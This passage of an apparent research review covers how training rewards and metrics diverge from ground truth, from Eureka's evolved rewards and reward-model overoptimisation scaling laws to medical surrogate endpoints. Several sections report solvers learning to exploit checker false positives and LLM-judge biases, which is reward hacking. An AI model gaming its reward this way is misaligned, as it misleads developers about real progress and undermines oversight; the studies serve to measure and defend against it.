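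The advantage of using a different reward disappears when the learner is no longer limited. In a related experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. A different reward helped greatly at intermediate planning depths but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's objective.

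### Eureka's evolved rewards

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used automated search to evolve reward functions that helped learners more than the task's own reward did. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write candidate reward functions for simulated robots.

GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions as short programs. Each program is used to train a robot by reinforcement learning, and a fixed measure of success scores the trained robot. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a record of its training, and writes 16 more. Five rounds, repeated from scratch five times, produce up to 400 candidates for each task. The evolved rewards trained better robots than expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks.

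To find out whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten the experts' rewards, the team computed both rewards for every step that a robot took during training and measured the correlation. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. The paper gives two examples of negative ones:

| Task | Correlation with the expert's reward | Score of the trained robot |
|---|---|---|
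| Turning an object in a robotic hand | −0.26 | 1.45 |
| Opening a cabinet with a robotic arm | −0.30 | 11.98 |

On this scale, 1 is normally the result of training with the expert's reward, and 0 is the result of training directly on the measure of success. Both evolved rewards therefore trained better robots than ground truth did. The 11.98 looks so large partly because the score is divided by the gap between the other two results, which may have been small for this task.

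The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare the evolved rewards with an expert's reward instead of with ground truth. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they designed were suboptimal. So an evolved reward could disagree with the expert's because it tracks success more closely.

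However, the published code for turning an object suggests that a reward can also work despite a mistake. Computers commonly describe an orientation by four numbers, and reversing all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. Yet the rotation part of this reward gives a perfectly aligned object 1.65 with one choice of signs and 1 with the other. An object half a turn away also gets 1. Someone checking the formula against ground truth would probably have rejected it, but it trained a better robot than the expert's reward did.

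Eureka selected every winner by ground truth, using a measure of success that was separate from the reward and that GPT-4 couldn't change. A reward therefore couldn't win by becoming more lenient, as a rubric could in the DecoEvo experiment that selected rubrics by score. Some later systems, such as *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, instead select reward code for its agreement with ground truth. This requires more direct evidence about individual outputs, but it would probably have rejected the flawed rotation formula.

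### Accurate scores that are too close together

A perfectly accurate metric can be a poor guide if it gives nearly the same score to everything the learner is likely to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this through reward variance, the spread of a metric's scores over the solver's own answers to a question. For two answers *y* and *y'* drawn independently from the solver,

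$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Pairwise agreement depends only on which answer scores higher, so it gives no information about this spread. Suppose a solver is equally likely to write any of four answers, and two metrics score them:

| Answer | True quality | Narrow metric | Wide metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
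| 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

The narrow metric orders all six pairs correctly, and the wide metric gets one wrong. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. That distance is at most 0.015 for the narrow metric and 0.4 for the wide one. If training can adjust each answer's probability separately, true quality initially rises in proportion to the covariance between the metric's scores and true quality. This covariance is 0.0025 for the narrow metric and 0.05 for the wide one, so the solver initially improves twenty times as fast with the less accurate metric.

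Multiplying the narrow metric's scores by twenty would remove the difference in this example. But real training estimates the pushes from a limited sample of answers, and the researchers warn that larger scores would also amplify the noise in those estimates. In their preliminary tests, scaling up the rewards didn't change the overall pattern.

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a given amount, whether that reward is the metric's or the true one. The minimum is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. Low variance makes the training updates small at the start, and the proof shows that they can't grow quickly afterwards.

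A second theorem shows that, for any starting solver, there is a perfectly accurate metric that makes learning arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate metric scores one good answer much higher than the rest and can rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it might order only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the solver still learns to give the good answer. The proof assumes a simplified solver with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The proof doesn't show how common such metrics are.

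The team then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the solver's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order. The table shows three of the five, together with the shrunken version and ArmoRM itself, after the team had put all the rewards on a common scale:

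| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the solver's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solver's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training questions, one learned reward model did better than ground truth. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall.

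Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the solver's answers. This contrast depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order on both measures, so their ranking can't show which one matters. The experiment is good evidence that very low variance slows learning, but weaker evidence that variance is better than accuracy for choosing between ordinary reward models.

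High variance alone isn't enough either. When the team trained several other solvers with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't produce the best true quality. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the first experiment's results better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94, though again over only six reward models.

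### Large errors that don't change the selection

Evolutionary computation, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best, has long relied on inaccurate metrics. A single simulation of the airflow around a part can take more than ten hours (Jin, *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, 2005). Engineers therefore train a faster model to estimate the result, and the search uses those estimates to choose which designs to keep.

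Jin, Hüsken and Sendhoff observed in 2003 that such a model can select well even when its numbers are far off. Suppose a search keeps the best two of five designs:

| Design | True value | Rough model | Precise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 48 | 85 | 46 |
| 3 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The rough model is off by 29 points on average but keeps designs 1 and 2, the correct pair. It also puts designs 3 and 4 in the wrong order, which doesn't matter because the search discards both. The precise model is off by only 0.8 points but keeps design 3 instead of design 2. That mistake does little harm because designs 2 and 3 are nearly equal, but the example shows that average error is the wrong statistic for judging how well a model selects designs.

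Some approximations are inaccurate on purpose. A search can get stuck on a design that is better than all similar designs but far from the best overall. Jin describes models that smooth out these minor peaks so that the search can move past them. The smoothed model gives many designs the wrong value, but it can still lead the search to a better design if its highest point stays near the true one, which is difficult to ensure.

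Jin also warns that a search guided only by an approximate model is very likely to end at a false optimum, a design that scores best on the model but is not actually the best. The usual remedy is to run the true evaluation on some designs, such as the one the model scores highest in each round, and use the results to update the model. An inaccurate model is less risky when it is used only to choose starting points or variations. Those steps are normally random, so even a rough model is usually an improvement.

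### Is a useful guide a valid metric?

Nearly all these results show that a reward is useful for a particular learner, not that it is valid as a measure. The bird's reward suits a bird that can't remember where it has looked, and a bird with a better memory would need it less. Agreement with ground truth on a fixed set of outputs, however, is the same whichever solver trains with the metric next.

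*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that how fast solvers learn from a reward model can depend on which solvers are learning. It constructs two reward models and two groups of solvers that start out equally good. Each group learns quickly from a different reward model, and swapping the models can make learning arbitrarily slow. Each reward model singles out a different good answer, and a group learns slowly when that answer is one it almost never writes. If fast learning established validity, the same reward model would be valid for one group and invalid for the other, even though the answers and their true quality hadn't changed.

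A reward that differs from the designer's objective can be a better guide in more than one setting. Sorg and colleagues designed a reward that discourages the simulated bird from entering places where its predictions have been unreliable. In a windy environment, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step with a version of this reward tuned for a different environment, 0.081 with a version tuned for the windy one, and 0.034 with the designer's objective. But the bird predicted its surroundings in the same way in both environments, so this is evidence that the reward suits that kind of learner, not that it measures worms eaten.

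The researchers could also tell that a reward was a good guide only because they measured the results separately, for example by the number of worms eaten or the robot's success. Without a separate measure, a developer couldn't distinguish a reward that disagrees with ground truth but trains agents well from one that is simply wrong.

Even that separate measure may need checking. Eureka measured a humanoid robot's success by its forward speed. Ma and colleagues also produced a second version by giving GPT-4 written comments on how the robot moved, and asked 20 people to compare videos of both. A large majority preferred the version based on comments, although it ran slightly slower. The original reward was an excellent guide to speed, but people cared about more than the robot's speed.

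## Why can a metric that agreed with ground truth stop agreeing?

Researchers measure a metric's agreement with ground truth on one set of outputs, but the loop then uses the metric to produce different ones. Agreement can fall even if the metric never changes. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs tends to favor those whose scores are too high, and as the solver improves, it starts to write outputs unlike those in the original set.

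### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the true quality of a solver's answers is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 8. The metric's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and pairwise agreement is 80%.

An answer that scores 70 may be excellent, or the metric may have overrated it, and on average it is some of each:

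$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = 50 + (\text{score} - 50) \times \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 6^2}$$

The expected quality is 62.8, so 7.2 of the 20 points above average are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves in general that a score's points above average divide between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

Best-of-N selection makes the error grow with N:

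| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | True quality if 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 70.7 | 38.7 |

The metric is right on average over all answers but overrates the one it scores highest out of 1,000 by 11.7 points. It also ranks the highest-scoring tenth of answers less accurately. Its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with true quality across all answers but only 0.48 within that tenth, because the scores there are close together while the errors are still spread out.

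True quality still never falls in the third column; only a different kind of error would make it fall. The last column shows what happens if one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the metric and scores 100, although its true quality is 20. A set of 16 answers rarely includes one like this, but a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which would then be selected for its high score. A developer who tested the metric on 500 answers would have a 61% chance of missing the flaw.

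Pushing a metric's score up until true quality stalls or falls is called over-optimisation.

### Moving away from the tested outputs

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N selection, changes what the solver writes, so a kind of answer that was rare or absent in the test set can become common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that longer is better without limit, in which case a solver trained with it will eventually write answers longer than any that people rated.

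Their 2022 experiments measured the whole course of over-optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a solver against each smaller model. The solver's true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

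Two formulas fit the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the solver's answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-*N*, the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they shrink.

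The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them further before the gain peaked. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to *N* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

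The usual safeguard, penalizing the solver for moving away from its starting version, had only the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting solver, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton think that unfamiliar outputs cause most of the fall in true score, since independent normal errors can't make it fall. That seems likely, but the curves alone don't prove it. In the table above, a rare flaw makes quality fall even though the solver never changes.

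*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a solver directly on preferences. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push a metric trained on *M* comparisons. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

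$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes about ln *M*, further optimisation can't bring more true quality, because the labels contain no more information to use. More labels help, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln *M* by only 40%.

Experiments tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score reached with each smaller reward model. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fits much worse. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of existing answers, but not a solver that learns to write new kinds of answer.

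### What a low test error guarantees

A very low error on the test set does not rule all this out. Fluri et al. (2025) studied that question for learned reward functions and concluded, in their subtitle, that "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is how far the resulting solver falls short of the best possible one.

The simplest case, with one question and a fixed list of possible answers, makes it clear what a low error does guarantee. Let *q*(*y*) be the true quality of answer *y* and *m*(*y*) the metric's score, both between 0 and 1, and let *D*(*y*) be the share of the test data that consists of answer *y*. The test error is

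$$\varepsilon = \sum_y D(y)\,|m(y) - q(y)|$$

Suppose the solver learns to give the answer $\hat y$ that the metric scores highest, while the best answer is really $y^*$. The metric can prefer $\hat y$ only if its errors on the two answers add up to at least the difference in their quality. If every answer makes up at least a share $d_{min}$ of the test data, those two errors can't add up to more than $\varepsilon / d_{min}$, so

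$$q(y^*) - q(\hat y) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{d_{min}}$$

A low enough test error therefore guarantees a good solver. But with 1,000 equally common answers, $d_{min}$ is 0.001, and the error must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. An error of 0.001 looks excellent but guarantees nothing, because the metric might be perfect on 999 answers and give the worst one a score of 1, tied with the best. If the best answer then scored slightly lower, the solver would choose the worst. A language model can write so many different answers that $d_{min}$ is practically zero.

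So the test error depends on the data distribution as well as on the metric. If that one bad answer makes up 0.1% of the test data but 60% of the trained solver's answers, the same metric has an error of 0.001 before training and 0.6 afterwards. In general, if no answer is more than *C* times as common among the new outputs as in the test data, the error on the new outputs is at most *C* times the test error.

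This explains why best-of-N is the safer use. An answer can win only if it is among the *N* drawn, so *C* is at most *N* when the developer tests the metric on the solver's ordinary answers. With 16 answers, a test error of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.016.

Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more common it can make a single answer, even with a penalty on KL divergence. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten makes it 100,000 times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 1.1. That is less than the KL divergence of best-of-16, which can make an answer at most 16 times as common. The penalty limits the average change, and a single bad answer can account for most of the change allowed.

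One response is to make the metric pessimistic by lowering the scores that the data leave uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu et al. that a solver trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant outputs well enough.

### Which errors a solver can exploit

A metric's worst errors do harm only if the solver finds them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether the solver finds these errors matters more than how often the metric is wrong. A false positive that depends on a feature of the answer is more dangerous than a random error, because a solver can learn to include that feature.

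Egashira et al., whose experiments the survey covers, built different false positives into a checker for arithmetic problems. A solver trained with a clean checker got 85.6% of answers right. One false positive lowered this to 0.6%, and another left it stuck at 64.3%. The solver didn't exploit a third, which worked only half the time.

The damage depended on how often the untrained solver triggered the false positive by chance, and on how much more reward this earned than its other answers. If honest answers already earn a reward 60% of the time, switching to a trick that works half the time lowers the average reward. Solvers that never produce the feature that triggers the false positive can't learn to use it.

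Solvers can also learn to trigger false positives in language models acting as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which 5 of 10 mathematics training runs with a pass-or-fail judge collapsed. In another, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Solvers learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

### Evidence of drift

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same judge can be much worse at catching a strong solver's mistakes than a weak one's. Fifteen language models solved problems and then judged one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of wrong answers from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so harder problems probably don't explain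 much of the difference.

The proposed explanation is that strong solvers make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Consistent with this, a separate model that checked the solutions found fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, in those from stronger solvers. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, so one Qwen model being lenient with another doesn't fully explain it.

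However, these are different solvers, not one solver at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi report more direct evidence from training runs. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. In a run that used the solver's own most common answer as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

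When researchers rephrased the answers of a solver trained with a process reward model, 43% of the solver's gain in reward disappeared. For example, if its score had risen from 0.50 to 0.70, rephrasing would have lowered it to about 0.61. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, a large part of the gain came from wording that the reward model scored more highly.

Not every metric error grows during training, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other had to pass a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, scored with the larger kind of test suite, the version trained with the original tests scored 0.20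 points lower (90% interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). The weak tests greatly inflated the model's measured performance during training but had no clear effect on its ability.

The share of rewards that went to false positives was also nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, and two other model families showed no growth either. These tests disagreed with ground truth from the start, and training didn't make the disagreement worse. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and most runs lasted only 400 steps, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

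An audit of all 2,821 false positives from the first model found that 48% were definitely wrong programs. Many of the others failed the larger suite because of faults in its tests or differences in convention, so that suite was also an imperfect reference.

### Scientist World

Optimising a measured score can also produce gains that carry over to new tasks. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 AI research papers that agents have turned into runnable tasks. An AI system tries to improve on the method in the paper and is scored on measured results such as accuracy or loss. The system can see half of the evaluation while it works, and the other half stays hidden until it finishes. A method that does much better on the visible half probably overfits or exploits a shortcut.

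On a sample of ten tasks, AI systems beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code and in 74% when they started from scratch. These figures average the visible and hidden halves, so a large gain on the visible half could conceal a small loss on the hidden half.

The training experiment is better evidence. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to propose research ideas, first by imitating earlier attempts and then by reinforcement learning on the measured results of 1,500 ideas. A stronger model carried out its ideas on ten papers kept out of training. A score of 0 matches the paper's method, and 100 is the average absolute difference from that method across a group of leading models. The median score rose from 41 to 84 after imitation and to 106 after reinforcement learning.

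This is a favourable case because the rewards came from running the experiments, not from a learned judge that the model could exploit, and the algorithm limited how far the model could move from its starting point. A hidden half also can't expose a scoring flaw that both halves share, because exploiting it raises both scores and leaves no gap between them.

### Measuring agreement again

The most direct remedy is to collect reference judgements on the improved solver's outputs and recalculate agreement. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training and reporting false positives and false negatives separately.

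A metric's overall accuracy can rise even as it gets much worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a metric accepts every right answer, and the share of wrong answers it rejects falls from 68% to 17%, as in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. If the solver meanwhile goes from 60% right to 90% right, the metric's accuracy rises from 87% to 92%, because there are fewer wrong answers for it to miss.

The same shortage means that re-measurement takes more labels as the solver improves. Estimating the rejection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers. Finding that many means labelling about 250 outputs when the solver is right 60% of the time, 1,000 at 90%, and 5,000 at 98%. A very large change takes fewer labels to detect. About 20 wrong answers from each stage would usually reveal a fall in the rejection rate from 68% to 17%, which means labelling 50 outputs at the start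 and 200 at the end.

When errors are stable, a check before training can save some of this work. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The tasks where this happened most were largely the ones where false positives later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards.

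Developers can also use the new labels to retrain the metric. If they split the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicts an extra gain in true score of

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

With β at 0.25 and *d* at 4, four rounds would add 1.4. This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good in its round as the first was at the start, which the researchers didn't test. Retraining also doesn't reduce ordinary selection error, which returns in each round.

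Ground-truth labels may need to be frequent. In Egashira et al.'s experiments, replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect checker every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the feature that triggered the false positive.

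## When could a task score stand in for agreement?

A task score can stand in for agreement when the metric only chooses between finished outputs. Suppose a solver has written two answers to every question, one right and one wrong, and the metric picks one of them. If its pairwise agreement is *a*, it picks the right answer with probability *a*. A random pick is right half the time and ground truth is always right, so

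$$\text{retained lift} = \frac{a - \frac{1}{2}}{1 - \frac{1}{2}} = 2a - 1$$

Agreement of 75% gives a retained lift of 50%, and agreement of 90% gives 80%. Anyone who knows a metric's agreement can calculate its retained lift, and vice versa. Retained lift cannot exceed 100%, because no metric can choose better than ground truth.

The formula still holds if some pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 400 have two right answers, 400 have one of each and 200 have two wrong ones. Picking at random scores 60%, picking by ground truth scores 80%, and picking by a metric that agrees with ground truth on 75% of the mixed pairs scores 70%, which is again half of the possible gain.

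With more than two outputs per question, two metrics with the same agreement can have very different retained lift, even on a fixed pool. Suppose each question has one right answer and nine wrong ones. A metric that always ranks the right answer second orders eight of the nine right-wrong pairs correctly, so its agreement is 89%. But it never picks the right answer, so its retained lift is (0 − 10) / (100 − 10) = −11%. Another metric might rank the right answer first on eight questions out of nine and last on the ninth. Its agreement is also 89%, but its retained lift is 88%.

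The size of each mistake matters too. When quality and errors were both normally distributed, 75% agreement retained 71% of the lift instead of 50%, because most of the pairs the metric misranked were nearly equal in quality. When answers are either right or wrong, every mistake loses the full difference in quality between a right answer and a wrong one.

### When the metric also shapes the outputs

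In most loops the metric's scores and critiques also change what the solver writes next, so two runs with different metrics choose from different pools of answers. Suppose the solver from the 1,000-question example improves in two separate runs. One run uses ground truth, which only marks answers right or wrong. The other uses a metric with 75% agreement, which also writes critiques that help the solver avoid common mistakes.

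| | Both answers right | One right | Both wrong | Score of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a random pick | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Guided by ground truth | 42% | 40% | 18% | 82% |
| Guided by the metric | 54% | 40% | 6% | 84% |

The metric still picks the wrong answer in a quarter of the mixed pairs, but its retained lift is 24 / 22 = 109%. The formula would then give an agreement of 105%, which is impossible.

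A retained lift above 100%, such as DUET's 157% on τ²-Bench, therefore can't come from agreement alone. Noise, a flawed reference or helpful critiques may also contribute. The same factors could equally affect a figure of 80%, which wouldn't look suspicious.

The formula fails in another way for reinforcement learning, which adds up many small updates, so random errors partly cancel out. According to the formula, rewards that were right 60% of the time should retain 20% of the lift, but Qwen2.5-7B retained 95% in the experiment with reversed rewards.

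### Verify by Doing

Lin and colleagues tested their grader on a fixed pool to separate choosing from generating. Their method, Verify by Doing, improves a solver and a grader together while they work on a single task, without reference answers. The solver and grader use the same language model with fixed weights. Only their instructions, rubrics and skills change, and these reset before the next task.

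Besides reading the solver's account of its work, the grader opens files, looks up records and runs calculations. On a task that called for a budget workbook, the starting grader checked only labels and headers. A revised version read the expense and revenue cells, so it could check the totals.

Each task takes three rounds, with two attempts per round:

1. The starting solver makes two attempts, and the grader inspects both. An editing program then proposes changes to the solver, the grader or both.
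2. In the next round, the current solver and the proposed one each make an attempt. The current grader and the proposed one inspect the same outputs, and a reviewer compares their reports. The new grader takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report whichever one it reads first.
3. The chosen grader selects the best output so far, which may come from an earlier round. The new solver takes over only if its own attempt wins two comparisons, each in both orders.
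4. The third round repeats this with new proposals, and the selected output becomes the final answer.

The separate rules for outputs and solvers are sensible because a better grader may show that an earlier attempt was right. On a customer-support task, both new attempts failed, but the revised grader selected a successful one from the previous round.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 600 office workflows in AutomationBench, 97 conversations in τ³ Banking and 133 professional tasks from GDPval. The first two benchmarks check the results directly, while a separate language model graded the GDPval work against official rubrics and experts' examples. These are the average scores over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731:

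| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the starting grader | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Adapted Red Queen method | 33.7 | 41.2 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Same, but the grader only reads existing records | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Same, but the grader never changes | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
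| HGM search with a fixed grader | 31.8 | 41.2 | 78.0 |
| HGM search with benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Verify by Doing beat the best competing method without outside feedback by 3.3, 4.1 and 2.3 points, and also led with a second model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both parts of the grader's design seem to help, though freezing the grader lowered scores by only 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as scores vary between runs.

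On AutomationBench, the HGM run with a fixed grader retained 9.5 / 20.3 = 47% of the lift of the HGM run with benchmark scores. The method's lift was 14.7 / 20.3 = 72% as large as that of the run with benchmark scores, but this isn't a retained lift because HGM is a different search that changes only the solver. The 47% figure comes from a closer match. Part of the advantage of the run with benchmark scores also came from using those scores to choose its final output from the finished attempts.

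In the fixed-pool test, Lin and colleagues had different graders choose among the six attempts that the starting solver had made at each AutomationBench task. The starting grader's choices passed 31.2% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the final graders from the adapted Red Queen method and 35.8% for those from Verify by Doing. All the graders chose from the same attempts, so the higher pass rates must come from better choices.

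A random pick from this pool should pass about as often as a single attempt, which passes 22.3% of the time. The starting grader therefore gained 8.9 points over a random pick, and the final graders from Verify by Doing gained 13.5. Retained lift can't be calculated without the share of tasks on which at least one of the six attempts passed, but that share is the same for every grader, so the final graders retained about 1.5 times as much lift as the starting one.

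Combining this test with the main results gives a fuller picture:

| | Six attempts by the starting solver | Attempts by an improving solver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grader | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Improved grader | 35.8% | 37.0% |

Improving only the grader adds 4.6 points, and improving only the solver adds 4.2. Improving both adds 5.8, much less than the sum. A developer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the better grader added only 1.6 points. One plausible reason is that a better solver leaves fewer tasks on which the choice matters, although differences of one or two points could also be noise.

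One example from the pool shows what the improved grader learned. Two attempts at a marketing task each sent three invoices totalling $7,200, but one also listed five sponsors it had skipped, although the instructions said to list only the items acted on. The starting grader's choice changed with the order in which the attempts were presented, and a tie-breaking rule then selected the one that failed. The improved grader chose the passing attempt in both orders.

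Another comparison in the paper is harder to interpret because the two methods judged different proposals. Verify by Doing rejected 89% of the proposed solver changes that made the output worse, and the adapted Red Queen method rejected 71%. Both accepted about 19% of all proposals. However, Verify by Doing judged 419 proposals that made the output worse, while the Red Queen method judged 170. If many of the 419 were obvious failures, the higher rejection rate needn't mean that Verify by Doing is a better grader.

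More inspection does not prevent misreading either. On a finance task, the grader mistook a file's save time for the report's date and replaced a passing answer with a failing one. The same model acts as solver, grader and reviewer, so all three may make the same mistake.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Counting deaths in a drug trial can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This is called a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters is called the true endpoint.

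Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate if testing whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. He turned this into conditions that researchers can check. With *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true endpoint, a simplified version is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S), \qquad P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$$

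The equation on the left requires the surrogate to capture everything the treatment does to the true endpoint. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help predict the true endpoint. The condition on the right requires the surrogate to carry some information about the true endpoint. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

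An invented example shows why predicting the outcome isn't enough. Suppose a drug steadies the heartbeat but is also slightly poisonous:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a steady heartbeat | 60% | 90% |
| Deaths among patients with a steady heartbeat | 2% | 6% |
| Deaths among patients with an irregular heartbeat | 8% | 12% |
| Deaths overall | 4.4% | 6.6% |

In both groups, patients with a steady heartbeat die less often. The drug gives more patients a steady heartbeat, yet patients who take it die more often. Researchers call this the surrogate paradox. Prentice's equation fails here because patients with a steady heartbeat have a 2% risk of death without the drug and a 6% risk with it.

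Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a known risk factor for sudden death, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explained that nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would reduce the risk. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The drugs improved this surrogate measure but more than doubled the death rate. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of the 755 patients who received flecainide or encainide (8.3%) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo (3.5%).

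For metrics, the task score is the surrogate, agreement is the true endpoint, and the choice of metric is the treatment. Cause and effect run the other way, since agreement is supposed to raise the task score, but the statistical condition is the same. Once a developer knows the task score, knowing how the metric was built should not help predict its agreement. The metric that wrote critiques violates this condition, because its solver scored 84% with 75% agreement, while perfect agreement produced a score of only 82%.

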